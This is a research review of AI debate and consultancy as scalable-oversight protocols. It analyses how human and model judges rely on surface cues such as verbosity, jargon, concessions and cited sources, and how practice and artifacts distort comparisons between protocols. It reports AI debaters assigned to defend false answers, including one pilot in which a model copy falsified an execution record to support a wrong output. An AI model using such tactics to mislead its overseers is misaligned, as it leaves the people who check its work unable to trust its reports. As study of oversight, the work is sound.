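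The five judges had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, so they needed few new instructions. In each of two pilots, every judge did two debates and two consultancies, which made 40 sessions. The first pilot used fairly easy functions and GPT-4-Turbo. The second used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus.

While preparing the pilots, the team tried separate prompts for the correct and incorrect sides. Every version produced large, detectable differences in style or formatting, so the team gave both sides the same prompt. Claude 3 Opus also refused to cooperate if the prompt suggested lying, so the team had to remove every such instruction. In the second pilot, another copy of the model helped the incorrect side by altering a step-by-step record of the program's execution to support the wrong output. The incorrect side could then cite this record.

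Judges' written explanations show which cues they used. One judge in the first pilot worked through the code and needed no help from the debaters. Another noticed that a debater had argued for its opponent's answer after being asked to argue against it. A third judged a question about a function that counts sentences beginning with "I", and distrusted an adviser who kept using words like "metaphorically" and "abstract" to explain why the function should count one in "Hello world". In a question about palindromes, a debater claimed that even numbers are more likely to be palindromes, then called that claim incorrect and admitted that its own answer was implausible.

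Judges relied on similar signs in the second pilot. One adviser refused to explain a condition in its argument and claimed that 14 is less than 5. The judge took both as evidence of lying. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the verdict rested partly on the content of the argument. Refusing to explain is a weaker sign, because an honest model may also fail to explain a difficult program.

In one verdict, a cue led the judge to the right answer for a bad reason. An adviser kept repeating that a list in the program ended up as 0, 1, infinity and 2, so the output was 2. The judge wasn't very confident, but decided that an adviser who gave the same evidence every time was probably telling the truth. The output was 2, but running the function gives the list as 0, 1, 4 and 2, so the adviser's evidence was partly wrong. A dishonest adviser with an altered record could have been just as consistent.

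The team abandoned the project in this form. On the easy questions, the models argued too badly for wrong answers, and on the harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. Judges were so accurate in consultancy that the setting couldn't represent a human facing a much more capable liar. The team didn't count this as evidence against debate. That seems right, because models that argue this badly for wrong answers are a poor test of debate or consultancy.

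The pilots provide good evidence that people use concessions, contradictions and evasive language when they can't assess the subject itself. It is less clear where they learned to do this. The five judges had seen many AI debates before, but no correct answers after their training week, and most people would be suspicious of these signs without any practice. A comparison group of newcomers might have shown whether experience with short stories had changed how the five judged arguments about code.

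### An experiment that planted the cues

The studies so far leave it unclear whether style changes verdicts or merely accompanies weak arguments. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this by changing how one side argued. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models write a debate about each, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

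- *Verbosity* made the argument longer by adding another reason with supporting facts.
- *Jargon* described ordinary facts in legal or technical language, such as calling a discrepancy a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- *Anchoring* kept returning to one early reason as the standard for judging everything else.
- *Fallacies* added faulty reasoning, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.

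Each change appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including the unchanged debates, there were 68 versions. The researchers preregistered the study but later departed from some of their plans. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate after one practice round with feedback.

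Taken together, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002). The results for each one are much less certain:

| Change to one side | Participants | Shift towards that side | 95% confidence interval | Participants who identified the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −1 to 22 | 21% |
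| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2 to 20 | 8% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −4 to 18 | 8% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −4 to 18 | 8% |

None of the four was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. Verbosity came closest to significance (p = 0.052), but its result is the hardest to interpret. The longer version contained an additional reason and more facts, so judges could have preferred it for its substance, and the experiment doesn't show that people favour length for its own sake.

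Ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect than the overall result suggests, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The reported shift is also half of the difference between two groups. When the first speaker's arguments were altered, 66.9% of people chose that speaker's side, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker's were altered. In the unchanged debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker's side, so altering the first speaker's arguments didn't make them more successful. All of the apparent gain came from altering the second speaker's arguments, though this may be noise, since the unchanged group had only 72 people.

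People also found these debates very difficult, identifying the culprit only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The New York judges, who could question the debaters and continue for more rounds, did far better in human debates. Style probably influences judges more when the arguments give them little else to judge by, so the same tricks might have influenced the New York judges less.

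Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may only mean that the first two stories were easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

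Recognising a trick may help judges resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who saw an altered debate. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more inclined to call it biased. Participants who said they were familiar with the bias followed it as often as those who said they weren't.

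Each participant judged one debate, so the 8.6 points reflect preferences that people already had. One practice round could hardly have taught them a cue, and there was no useful cue to learn, because the changes favoured the true and false sides equally (a validity of 0.5). In a less balanced dataset, the same preferences would affect accuracy before judges had learned anything. If verbosity does move verdicts by 11 points and the correct side is wordier in 70% of debates, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 11, or 4.4 points, and it falls by the same amount if the incorrect side is wordier that often.

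## How learned cues distort comparisons between protocols

A cue that adds four points to judges' accuracy does no harm to a comparison between debate and consultancy if it adds four points to both. Debate studies usually present that comparison as their main result, so a critic has to show more than that judges could learn artifacts. The full argument has four premises:

1. The study contains artifacts.
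2. Judges learn them.
3. The artifacts raise accuracy more under one protocol than under the other.
4. The artifacts would not help in the setting that researchers want to predict.

Some criticisms need only part of this argument:

| Conclusion | Artifacts exist | Judges learn them | They help one protocol more | They fail in the target setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice raises accuracy for reasons specific to the study | needed | needed | | |
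| Accuracy in the study is too optimistic about the target setting | needed | needed | | needed |
| Learned artifacts changed the measured protocol gain | needed | needed | needed | |
| The measured gain is therefore a poor guide to the target setting | needed | needed | needed | needed |

A preference that judges had before the experiment can distort a protocol's measured gain in the same way as a learned cue. Whether they learned it during the experiment matters when someone wants to attribute the distortion to practice.

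The evidence for the four premises is uneven. The stray word "critique" in Khan and colleagues' revised arguments shows that artifacts exist. No debate study has measured whether judges learn them, but a fact-checking experiment shows how much experience can matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in one wave of experiments and 82.7% in a later one. In the later wave, the type of AI help that had worked best earlier did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone (p = 0.647). A gain from AI help can therefore disappear because the baseline group has improved. Those people may have become better at checking facts or just more familiar with the test, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

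Nobody has measured cue validity separately for debate and consultancy, but the two protocols give judges different things to notice. A debate judge can see which side quotes more, while a consultancy judge has to know how much an honest adviser usually quotes. The consultancy judge can, however, spend the whole session testing one adviser, at least in some versions. In Khan and colleagues' static consultancies, the human judge only read GPT-4-Turbo's exchange with the adviser, so she couldn't test the adviser herself. Debate beat consultancy both in this version (p = 0.001) and when human judges asked the questions (p = 0.048), so its advantage doesn't depend on who asked them.

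Whether a learned cue would fail depends on the setting researchers want to predict. Almost every artifact would still help judges with another batch of QuALITY debates, but a theory about how question writers think would be useless for supervising a system whose users ask their own questions.

### A simple model of the distortion

Suppose that a judge settles a share *s* of cases from the evidence, always correctly, and follows a cue with validity *v* in the rest. Then

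accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*

Let *s* be 0.6 in debate and 0.5 in consultancy, because an opponent brings out evidence that a lone adviser would leave out. A judge with no useful cue guesses in the remaining cases, so *v* is 0.5 and debate's gain is 5 points. The other rows of the table keep these values of *s* and change only the cues.

| *v* in debate | *v* in consultancy | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy | Gain of debate |
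|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 90% | 77.5% | 12.5 points |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 88% | 85% | 3 points |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 82% | 87.5% | −5.5 points |

When the better cue is in debate, debate's measured gain over consultancy more than doubles, although debate is no better at bringing out evidence than before. Consultancy appears to be the better protocol when it has the better cue. A researcher who saw only the accuracy figures could not tell these cases from real differences between the protocols.

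The row with equal validities is less obvious. A cue that works equally well in both protocols still hides part of the gain, because judges rely on it more often in consultancy, where the evidence settles fewer cases. It adds 8 points to debate and 10 to consultancy. In general, when *v* is the same in both protocols, the gain is

(*s* in debate − *s* in consultancy) × (1 − *v*)

As the shared cue approaches perfection, the gain shrinks to zero. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the cue is equally valid in both protocols, and the premise that the cue helps them unequally has to refer to help measured in points of accuracy.

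We can also use the model to work backwards from the New York results, where judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. If judges had no useful cues, debate's true gain over consultancy is the measured 10 points. If they had a cue with a validity of 0.7 in debate and none in consultancy, debate accuracy without the cue would have been about 73%, and the gain would vanish. If the cue was in consultancy instead, consultancy accuracy without it would have been about 57%, and the true gain would be 27 points. These validities are invented, but none is extreme, and the two measured accuracies fit all three cases equally well.

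The model leaves out a good deal, including misleading evidence, such as a dishonest adviser's selective quotations. A cue may also fail to separate the two answers in some cases, and it may work worse in exactly the cases that the evidence leaves open, because the correct side has often argued badly there. Practice can also raise *s*, as intended, so a gain that changes over time doesn't prove that judges have learned artifacts.

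The model also assumes that judges turn to a cue only when the evidence runs out. Suppose a debate judge lets a cue with a validity of 0.55 overrule the evidence in a fifth of the cases that she would have settled correctly. Her accuracy is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.55 ≈ 0.77

which is lower than the 80% she would get by ignoring the cue and guessing. A weak cue can thus reduce accuracy even within the study, if judges trust it too much.

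### Unequal experience in the New York study

Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline in June, and added AI debaters to their platform in July. Many judges had therefore practised on human debates before they saw a consultancy. The team acknowledges that it did not control data collection perfectly across the four settings, and that the group of participants changed with people's availability over the spring and summer.

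The difference in experience may have been modest, since the average person judged only about eight human debates and five human consultancies. However, some worked much faster than others, and people also got practice by debating.

We don't know which protocol this order favoured, because it could have biased the comparison in either direction. Judges came to consultancy with more knowledge of the questions, and the review meetings concentrated on consultancy and AI debaters. Both would raise consultancy accuracy and make debate's advantage look too small. But judges also had more practice with debate, and some of the habits they learned there may have hurt their accuracy in consultancy. For example, a debate judge learns to give some credit to a claim that nobody has refuted, which is a poor rule when there is no opponent. By June many of the advisers had also practised defending false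 answers in debates, which would lower consultancy accuracy and increase debate's advantage.

Michael and colleagues did check whether differences between judges could explain their result. They fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect of each setting while allowing individual judges to differ:

log-odds of a correct verdict = *β*₀ + *β*(setting) + *u*(judge) + *u*(judge, setting)

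Here *β*₀ is the level for human debate, and *β*(setting) is the average difference between another setting and human debate. The first *u* is a judge's general skill, and the second is how much better or worse that judge does in a particular setting. The team estimated *β*₀ at 1.8 and the effect of human consultancy at −0.7 (p = 0.0487). Converted into probabilities, these estimates mean that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy.

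Without the model's terms for individual judges, debate would have looked better than it was if the best judges had happened to do most of the debates. But the model doesn't account for when a judge gave a verdict, so her verdicts in her first debate in February and her last in August have the same predicted chance of being correct. The terms for each judge's skill in a setting don't solve this, because they average zero across judges. If extra experience helped everyone in consultancy, the benefit would be included in the estimated effect of consultancy.

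A moderate effect of experience could change the result considerably. If the extra practice raised judges' log-odds of being right in consultancy by 0.3, their consultancy accuracy with equal experience would have been 69%, and debate's advantage would be 17 points instead of the fitted model's 11. If habits from debate instead lowered those log-odds by 0.3, consultancy accuracy with equal experience would have been 80%, and debate's advantage would be only 6 points.

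Researchers could add each judge's number of previously completed sessions to the model, with a separate effect for each setting. Most of the information would have to come from June onwards, because there were no consultancies before then. They could also compare only the sessions from those months, but the difference between debate and consultancy is barely significant in the full data and would probably not be significant in a smaller sample.

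The same problem affects comparisons between human and AI debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate is more accurate when the debaters are more skilled. Part of their evidence is that judges were 84% accurate with human debaters and 78% accurate with GPT-4. All the GPT-4 debates came late in the study, when judges knew the questions well but had little experience of GPT-4. The difference between human and AI debate was also not significant in the mixed-effects model (p = 0.26).

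Khan and colleagues avoided most of this problem. Within each experiment, they used a Latin square to rotate questions among the protocols, so different judges saw the same question under different protocols. Each judge also saw the questions in random order, so at every stage of the main test, the judges of debates and consultancies were equally experienced. Judges did have slightly more earlier practice with debate, because one preliminary experiment consisted entirely of debates, about 16 per judge.

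A Latin square can't prevent practice in one protocol from affecting performance in the other. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) found such an effect in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. People who had trained with AI assistance later scored 0.710 without it, compared with 0.678 for people who had never had it. A judge who alternates between debate and consultancy may carry habits from one to the other, which could make the protocols look more alike or more different than they would with separate groups of judges.

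### Gains over a no-argument baseline

Debate judges and judges in the no-argument baseline can both use cues in the wording of the answers, but these cues matter most in the baseline, where judges have nothing else to use. In the model, *s* is zero without arguments, so baseline accuracy is *v* and the gain from debate is *s*(1 − *v*). Cues in the wording therefore raise debate accuracy but lower the gain over this baseline.

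This is also why both groups need the same amount of practice. Suppose practised judges can find the right answer from the wording 60% of the time and newcomers 50% of the time, and evidence settles 60% of debates for both groups.

| Debate judges | Baseline judges | Debate accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Newcomers | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Practised | Practised | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
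| Practised | Newcomers | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Newcomers | Practised | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The first two rows are both fair comparisons, though for different groups of people. The 34-point gain is larger than either group would show on its own, because part of it comes from what judges have learned about the questions rather than from debate.

Khan and colleagues handled this well, because the judges in their no-argument experiment had about as much practice as those in the main test. But the two experiments used different questions, so the 28-point gap between 88% and 60% may partly reflect a difference in how easily judges could guess the answers.

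Even a well-matched baseline only accounts for cues in the question and answers. If judges in debates also count quotations, debate's measured gain over the baseline includes any accuracy that comes from counting.

Some studies use each judge's own first answer as the baseline, which guarantees equal practice. This can change the result a lot when groups start from different levels. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate led by about 9 points in final accuracy but by about 19 points in improvement. Some of the larger figure may be luck, since a group that happens to start below 50% has more room to rise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the groups started closer together, at 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy, and finished at 70.1% and 60.0%. Debate led by about 10 points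 in final accuracy and about 8 in improvement.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

A more basic reason a no-argument baseline is easy to beat is that its judges have less information, as Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They also consider consultancy a weak baseline, since judges unsurprisingly do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) makes the same point about its own finding that debate beats consultancy.

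One alternative is *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, but this has the opposite problem. Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics questions more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it wrote would score over 90% without checking anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge can reward a stronger model's answers correctly. It doesn't force advisers to defend false answers, because that would weaken consultancy. This suits the paper's question, but it doesn't show how judges would cope with an adviser trying to mislead them.

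Another option is *double consultancy*, where the judge hears a separate case for each answer but neither side rebuts the other. *Confirmation bias* reports that it was the strongest baseline tried in the study that introduced it. It is also useful for studying artifacts because the judge can compare the two sides' length, style and quotations as she would in a debate, so these cues no longer favour debate simply because it has two sides. If judges still do better with debate, rebuttal becomes a more likely explanation, although shared cues can hide part of the gain and rebuttals can contain cues of their own.

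Sudhir and colleagues would replace judge accuracy with the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(honest) − log *p*(lying)

The measure is log *p*(honest) − log *p*(lying), where *p*(honest) is the probability the judge gives to the system's answer when the system argues for the right answer, and *p*(lying) is the probability when it argues for the wrong one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The measure doesn't depend on how often advisers choose to lie, which removes one difficulty in comparing protocols, but artifacts can still distort it. A judge who recognised GPT-4's clumsy lies would give them a low probability, and the protocol would score well because of a weakness in one model.

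### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 10 points means more if only 12 points were available. *Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, expresses a protocol's gain as a share of the possible improvement. The measure comes from a 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their original version, for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. Khan and colleagues adapted it to debate:

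PGR = (protocol accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (expert accuracy − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is a judge without arguments, and the expert is a judge who can read the whole text. A PGR of 0 means the protocol added nothing, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as giving the judge the text.

Khan and colleagues calculated PGR for their model judges, but we can also calculate it for their human judges. Baseline accuracy was 60%, compared with 88% for debate and 78% for consultancy. Careful readers scored about 89% on QuALITY's HARD questions. PGR is therefore (88 − 60)/(89 − 60), or 0.97, for debate and (78 − 60)/(89 − 60), or 0.62, for consultancy.

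These figures are less exact than they look. Khan and colleagues expected experts to score above 89% on their questions, because they had kept only questions that every careful reader answered correctly. If the true expert figure is 95%, the PGR of debate falls to 0.80 and that of consultancy to 0.51. The baseline is uncertain too. If judges' guesses on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the baseline could be anywhere from 49% to 71%. Across that range, the PGR of consultancy falls from 0.73 to 0.39, even with experts at 89%.

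PGR does have one advantage over a simple gain when judges use cues in the wording. If experts are always right, the model gives

PGR = *s*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *v*) = *s*

The cue cancels out only if it is equally useful in both conditions. PGR then equals *s*, the share of cases that judges settled from evidence. With *s* at 0.6, comparing practised debate judges who score 84% with newcomers who score 50% without arguments would give a PGR of 0.68. A cue in the arguments causes a larger error, because the baseline judges never see it. If such a cue has a validity of 0.75, debate accuracy is 90% and PGR is 0.8, although judges still settle only 60% of cases from evidence.

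The ratio also becomes unstable when experts barely outperform the baseline, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the baseline scores higher. Experts in a debate study need the same practice as everyone else, since someone who has read the story may still lose points by not knowing which answer the question writer intended.

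## Results on other datasets and with new judges

If debate's ten-point lead over consultancy came from habits that judges picked up over months of work on QuALITY stories, it should disappear when new people judge other questions. Several research teams have tried debate on other questions or with new judges, though usually not to test this explanation. Debate beat consultancy in most of these experiments, but it did much worse against stronger baselines, and some of the new questions have artifacts of their own.

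### Short debates and model judges

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest human debates about QuALITY stories in 2022. People argued for both answers to a question, first in one-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. Neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judges could skim the story for a limited time, so the debaters had less to tell them.

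A year later, the New York study found an advantage for debate on the same collection, with judges who practised for months. The New York team also ran longer debates, hid the story completely and compared debate with consultancy instead of with judges who saw no arguments. The practice or any of these other changes could explain why one study found a gain and the other did not.

Model judges can't learn cues from practice because they retain nothing between sessions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used four language models as judges on nine collections of questions, including QuALITY, school mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model at least as strong as any of the judges, argued the cases. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, so its lead doesn't depend on practised judges or old science fiction. The researchers also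 paired each right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one instead of the most tempting one, so cues that depend on tempting wrong answers can't fully explain debate's lead.

Debate had a smaller advantage over judges who answered the question on their own than over consultancy. It helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, although judges who read the text themselves did better still. On the other tasks, where everyone had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over judges working alone. Much of its lead over consultancy on those tasks must therefore come from how badly judges do with an adviser who is wrong half the time.

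Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, on questions about code and logic, debate improved on the baselines only when the judge model was above a certain level of capability. A study can therefore find no benefit from debate because its judges are too weak to follow the arguments, whatever cues the questions contain.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many of the human judges already had opinions. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. In the COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o argued that a claim was true or false. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. The judges were Americans recruited online. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed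 that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

Each judge first said whether the claim was true, then read three rounds of argument, commenting on each, and judged the claim again. Sixty-eight people completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and 51 completed an average of 8.8 debates each. A session ended when the judge explained the verdict, and no step revealed the right answer.

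These judges had little opportunity to learn cues during the study. Even if they had seen the answer after all 15 or so sessions, the ideal observer described earlier would have reached odds of only about 3.5 to 1 for a cue with a validity of 0.7. Without answers, a judge could only treat her own verdicts as correct. If she was right 70% of the time and her mistakes were unrelated to the cue, its validity would appear to be

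0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

which is hard to distinguish from chance in so few sessions.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the debate judges were more carefully selected and more experienced. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges, favouring people who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Suppose the other 17 had scored 50% in consultancy, the same as guessing, and everyone had done the same number of tasks. All 68 together scored 60%, so the 51 would have scored about 63%. Selection would then account for about 3 points of debate's 10-point lead. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove this effect, but they would still have had more experience by the time they judged debates.

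Part of debate's lead over consultancy also comes from consultancy making judges less accurate. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges would have done better to ignore the adviser and say 50% every time.

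The COVID-19 claims may also have an artifact that QuALITY lacks. The researchers gave the debaters web sources to cite, some supporting the true version of a claim and others the false version. They found factual sources easily, but for misinformation they often had to search unreliable sites or look further down the search results. The arguments cited these sources by web address, so a judge could compare the two sides and trust the one that cited familiar news outlets or scientific journals. In consultancy, the judge saw only one side's sources, which would make this cue less useful.

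Checking who stands behind a claim is sensible in everyday life, and it works especially well on questions that reputable outlets have already settled. The researchers used such questions so that they could tell which claims were true. A supervisor who asks an AI system about an unpublished experiment won't find a newspaper supporting one answer and a conspiracy site supporting another.

The results give some reason to doubt the simplest version of this worry, that true claims just matched mainstream opinion. If they had, judges with mainstream beliefs should have done better than sceptics. In consultancy, mainstream judges had somewhat lower odds of a correct verdict, though the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.70, p = 0.11), and in debate the two groups were about equal. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among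 sceptics (4.7 points), but this difference was not statistically significant either. The researchers had also screened out claims whose wording gave away the answer. Neither the results nor the screening shows whether judges relied on the cited sources.

Some cues that separate honest from dishonest advisers are weak. Two language models rated the persuasion strategies in each consultancy, and they agreed that the adviser was encouraging critical thinking in 20% to 23% of the consultancies where it was wrong and 15% of those where it was right. An adviser who used this strategy was therefore defending the wrong answer about 59% of the time. By the earlier calculation, a judge would need more than 150 revealed answers to learn such a cue, and it appeared in only about a fifth of the sessions.

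### One judgment per person

Carro and colleagues excluded practice more fully by giving each of their 507 participants only one session. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges in each group began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

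Judges became significantly more accurate after a debate (p = 0.028) and slightly less accurate after a consultancy, but this does not establish that the two protocols differ. Debate's lead of about 9 points in final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 24, assuming groups of 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, which fit the published percentages.

Two other groups also judged a debate before discussing it, one with other people and the other with two AI models, so their answers before the discussion are further evidence about debate. The group sizes in the table are again calculated from the percentages.

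| Group | People | Accuracy before arguments | Accuracy after arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points across the three groups, compared with 16 in the first group alone. The first group's larger gain is probably due in part to its low starting accuracy. Across all three groups, accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a confidence interval from roughly −2 to 22. This is reasonable evidence that debate can help first-time judges, and weaker evidence that it helps them more than consultancy does.

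People who judged many of Carro and colleagues' statements could easily learn to exploit them, because all the statements about a topic follow from either one true general belief or one false one. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement says that American policy limited an existing market, and the false one says that it supported exploratory research. In another pair, the true statement says that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight, and the false one says that it involved a test flight. A judge who learned the first answer could easily guess the second. Judges could not use this cue within a single session, but it would be very useful to regular judges who received feedback on the same dataset.

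The debaters' instructions could affect even a new judge's decisions. A debater defending a false statement had to argue in line with the false general belief, so it couldn't switch to a narrower claim that was nearly true. A sweeping falsehood is probably easier for an opponent to refute. The adviser in consultancy followed the same rule but had no opponent, so the rule may have increased debate's lead over consultancy. The researchers acknowledge that no experts in these subjects checked the statements.

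In the last debate condition, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question that had been debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the data are too sparse to be sure. The true accuracy of judges asked about a different statement could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than that of the other judges. Even if the benefit does carry over, these judges took a fact about the topic from the debate, such as the existence of supersonic airliners, rather than an ability to judge arguments.

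### When the adviser is usually right

The least favourable human results come from *Confirmation bias*, which used a harder comparison. In its first experiment, 192 participants answered two-option questions that required specialist knowledge. An older version of GPT-4 got 75% of them right. All the participants could discuss each question with the model, which they knew was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers, which was similar to double consultancy because neither argument responded to the other.

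Reading both arguments gave people no overall advantage, although it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

We would expect the mixed result in the first experiment if a second argument makes people more suspicious in general. As a made-up example, suppose that with the adviser alone, judges accept 95% of its right answers and reject 20% of its wrong ones. After reading a case for the other answer, they accept 87% of the right answers and reject 40% of the wrong ones. Whether the second argument improves their overall accuracy then depends on how often the adviser is right.

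| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy with adviser alone | Accuracy with both arguments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 6 points |
| 75% | 76.3% | 75.3% | −1 point |
| 90% | 87.5% | 82.3% | −5.2 points |

The judges behave identically in every row. When the adviser is right half the time, the second argument helps if it leads judges to newly reject more wrong answers than right ones. When the adviser is right 75% of the time, right answers are three times as common as wrong ones, so the second argument helps only if the share of wrong answers that judges newly reject is more than three times the share of right answers that they newly reject. A protocol can therefore beat consultancy in the New York design but fail to beat open consultancy, even with the same cues.

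Model judges showed a similar pattern. When *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* let the adviser choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. The better protocol therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong, and on how much worse it is to accept a false answer than to reject a true one.

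In this setting, judges can treat the model's endorsement of an answer as a cue. Trusting the model was right 75% of the time on these questions, because the researchers chose questions that the model could answer at that rate. A judge who follows this cue looks like a competent supervisor until the questions get harder or the model starts to deceive.

This may have happened in an earlier, more optimistic study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people working with a model answered better than either could alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the original success could be explained by people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can do better than the person or the model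 alone without anyone evaluating an argument, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

### Why new judges on new questions are not a transfer test

Judges in the COVID-19 study did better with debate than with consultancy after about 15 sessions on a subject unrelated to QuALITY, so long exposure to the QuALITY stories can't explain debate's advantage there. This also makes it less likely that the advantage in the founding studies came entirely from practice, since debate seems able to help without it.

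We can learn little from the COVID-19 results about how large the artifact was in Khan and colleagues' study. The results would be the same if learned cues had supplied four of the ten points in that study's lead. Both studies found leads of about ten points, but they used different judges, debaters and questions, so the leads could have different causes.

A missing advantage is just as difficult to interpret. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. The model had no learned habits to lose, and the researchers suggest instead that it already knew most of the facts and that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If practised human judges had produced the same figures, it would have been easy to blame the loss of familiar cues.

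Across the studies, judges with more practice were more accurate, but differences between the tasks could also explain this. Accuracy was 88% among Khan and colleagues' judges, who made a few hundred judgments each; 84% in the New York study, with about 22 sessions per judge; 70% on the COVID-19 claims, with about nine debates per judge; and 59% among the participants who judged only once. The first two groups judged debates about a hidden story, with quotations that they knew were genuine. The others had to assess claims about the real world without reliable access to the evidence, which would be harder for anyone.

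A transfer test would separate these explanations by comparing practised judges with newcomers on unfamiliar material. The pilots with computer code came closest, because their judges were veterans of Khan and colleagues' debates, but they were tiny and included no newcomers. The larger studies recruited new people to judge the new questions, so they lacked practised judges. Nobody knows whether the judges who did so well on QuALITY would have beaten those newcomers or been misled by experience.

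## How researchers detect and break reliance on cues

Researchers can start looking for learned cues without recruiting anyone, because old debates and verdicts contain much of the information they need. The easiest check, which doesn't need the verdicts, is to give a simple program only the surface features of each debate, such as speech length, number of quotations and the wording of the two answers, and measure how often it picks the correct side.

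### Predicting the answer from surface features

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) applied this check to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for testing language models. The crowd workers who wrote SNLI read a description of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A program given only these sentences, without the descriptions, sorted them into the three types with 67% accuracy, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common type. Words such as "nobody" and "no" were a strong sign of a false sentence.

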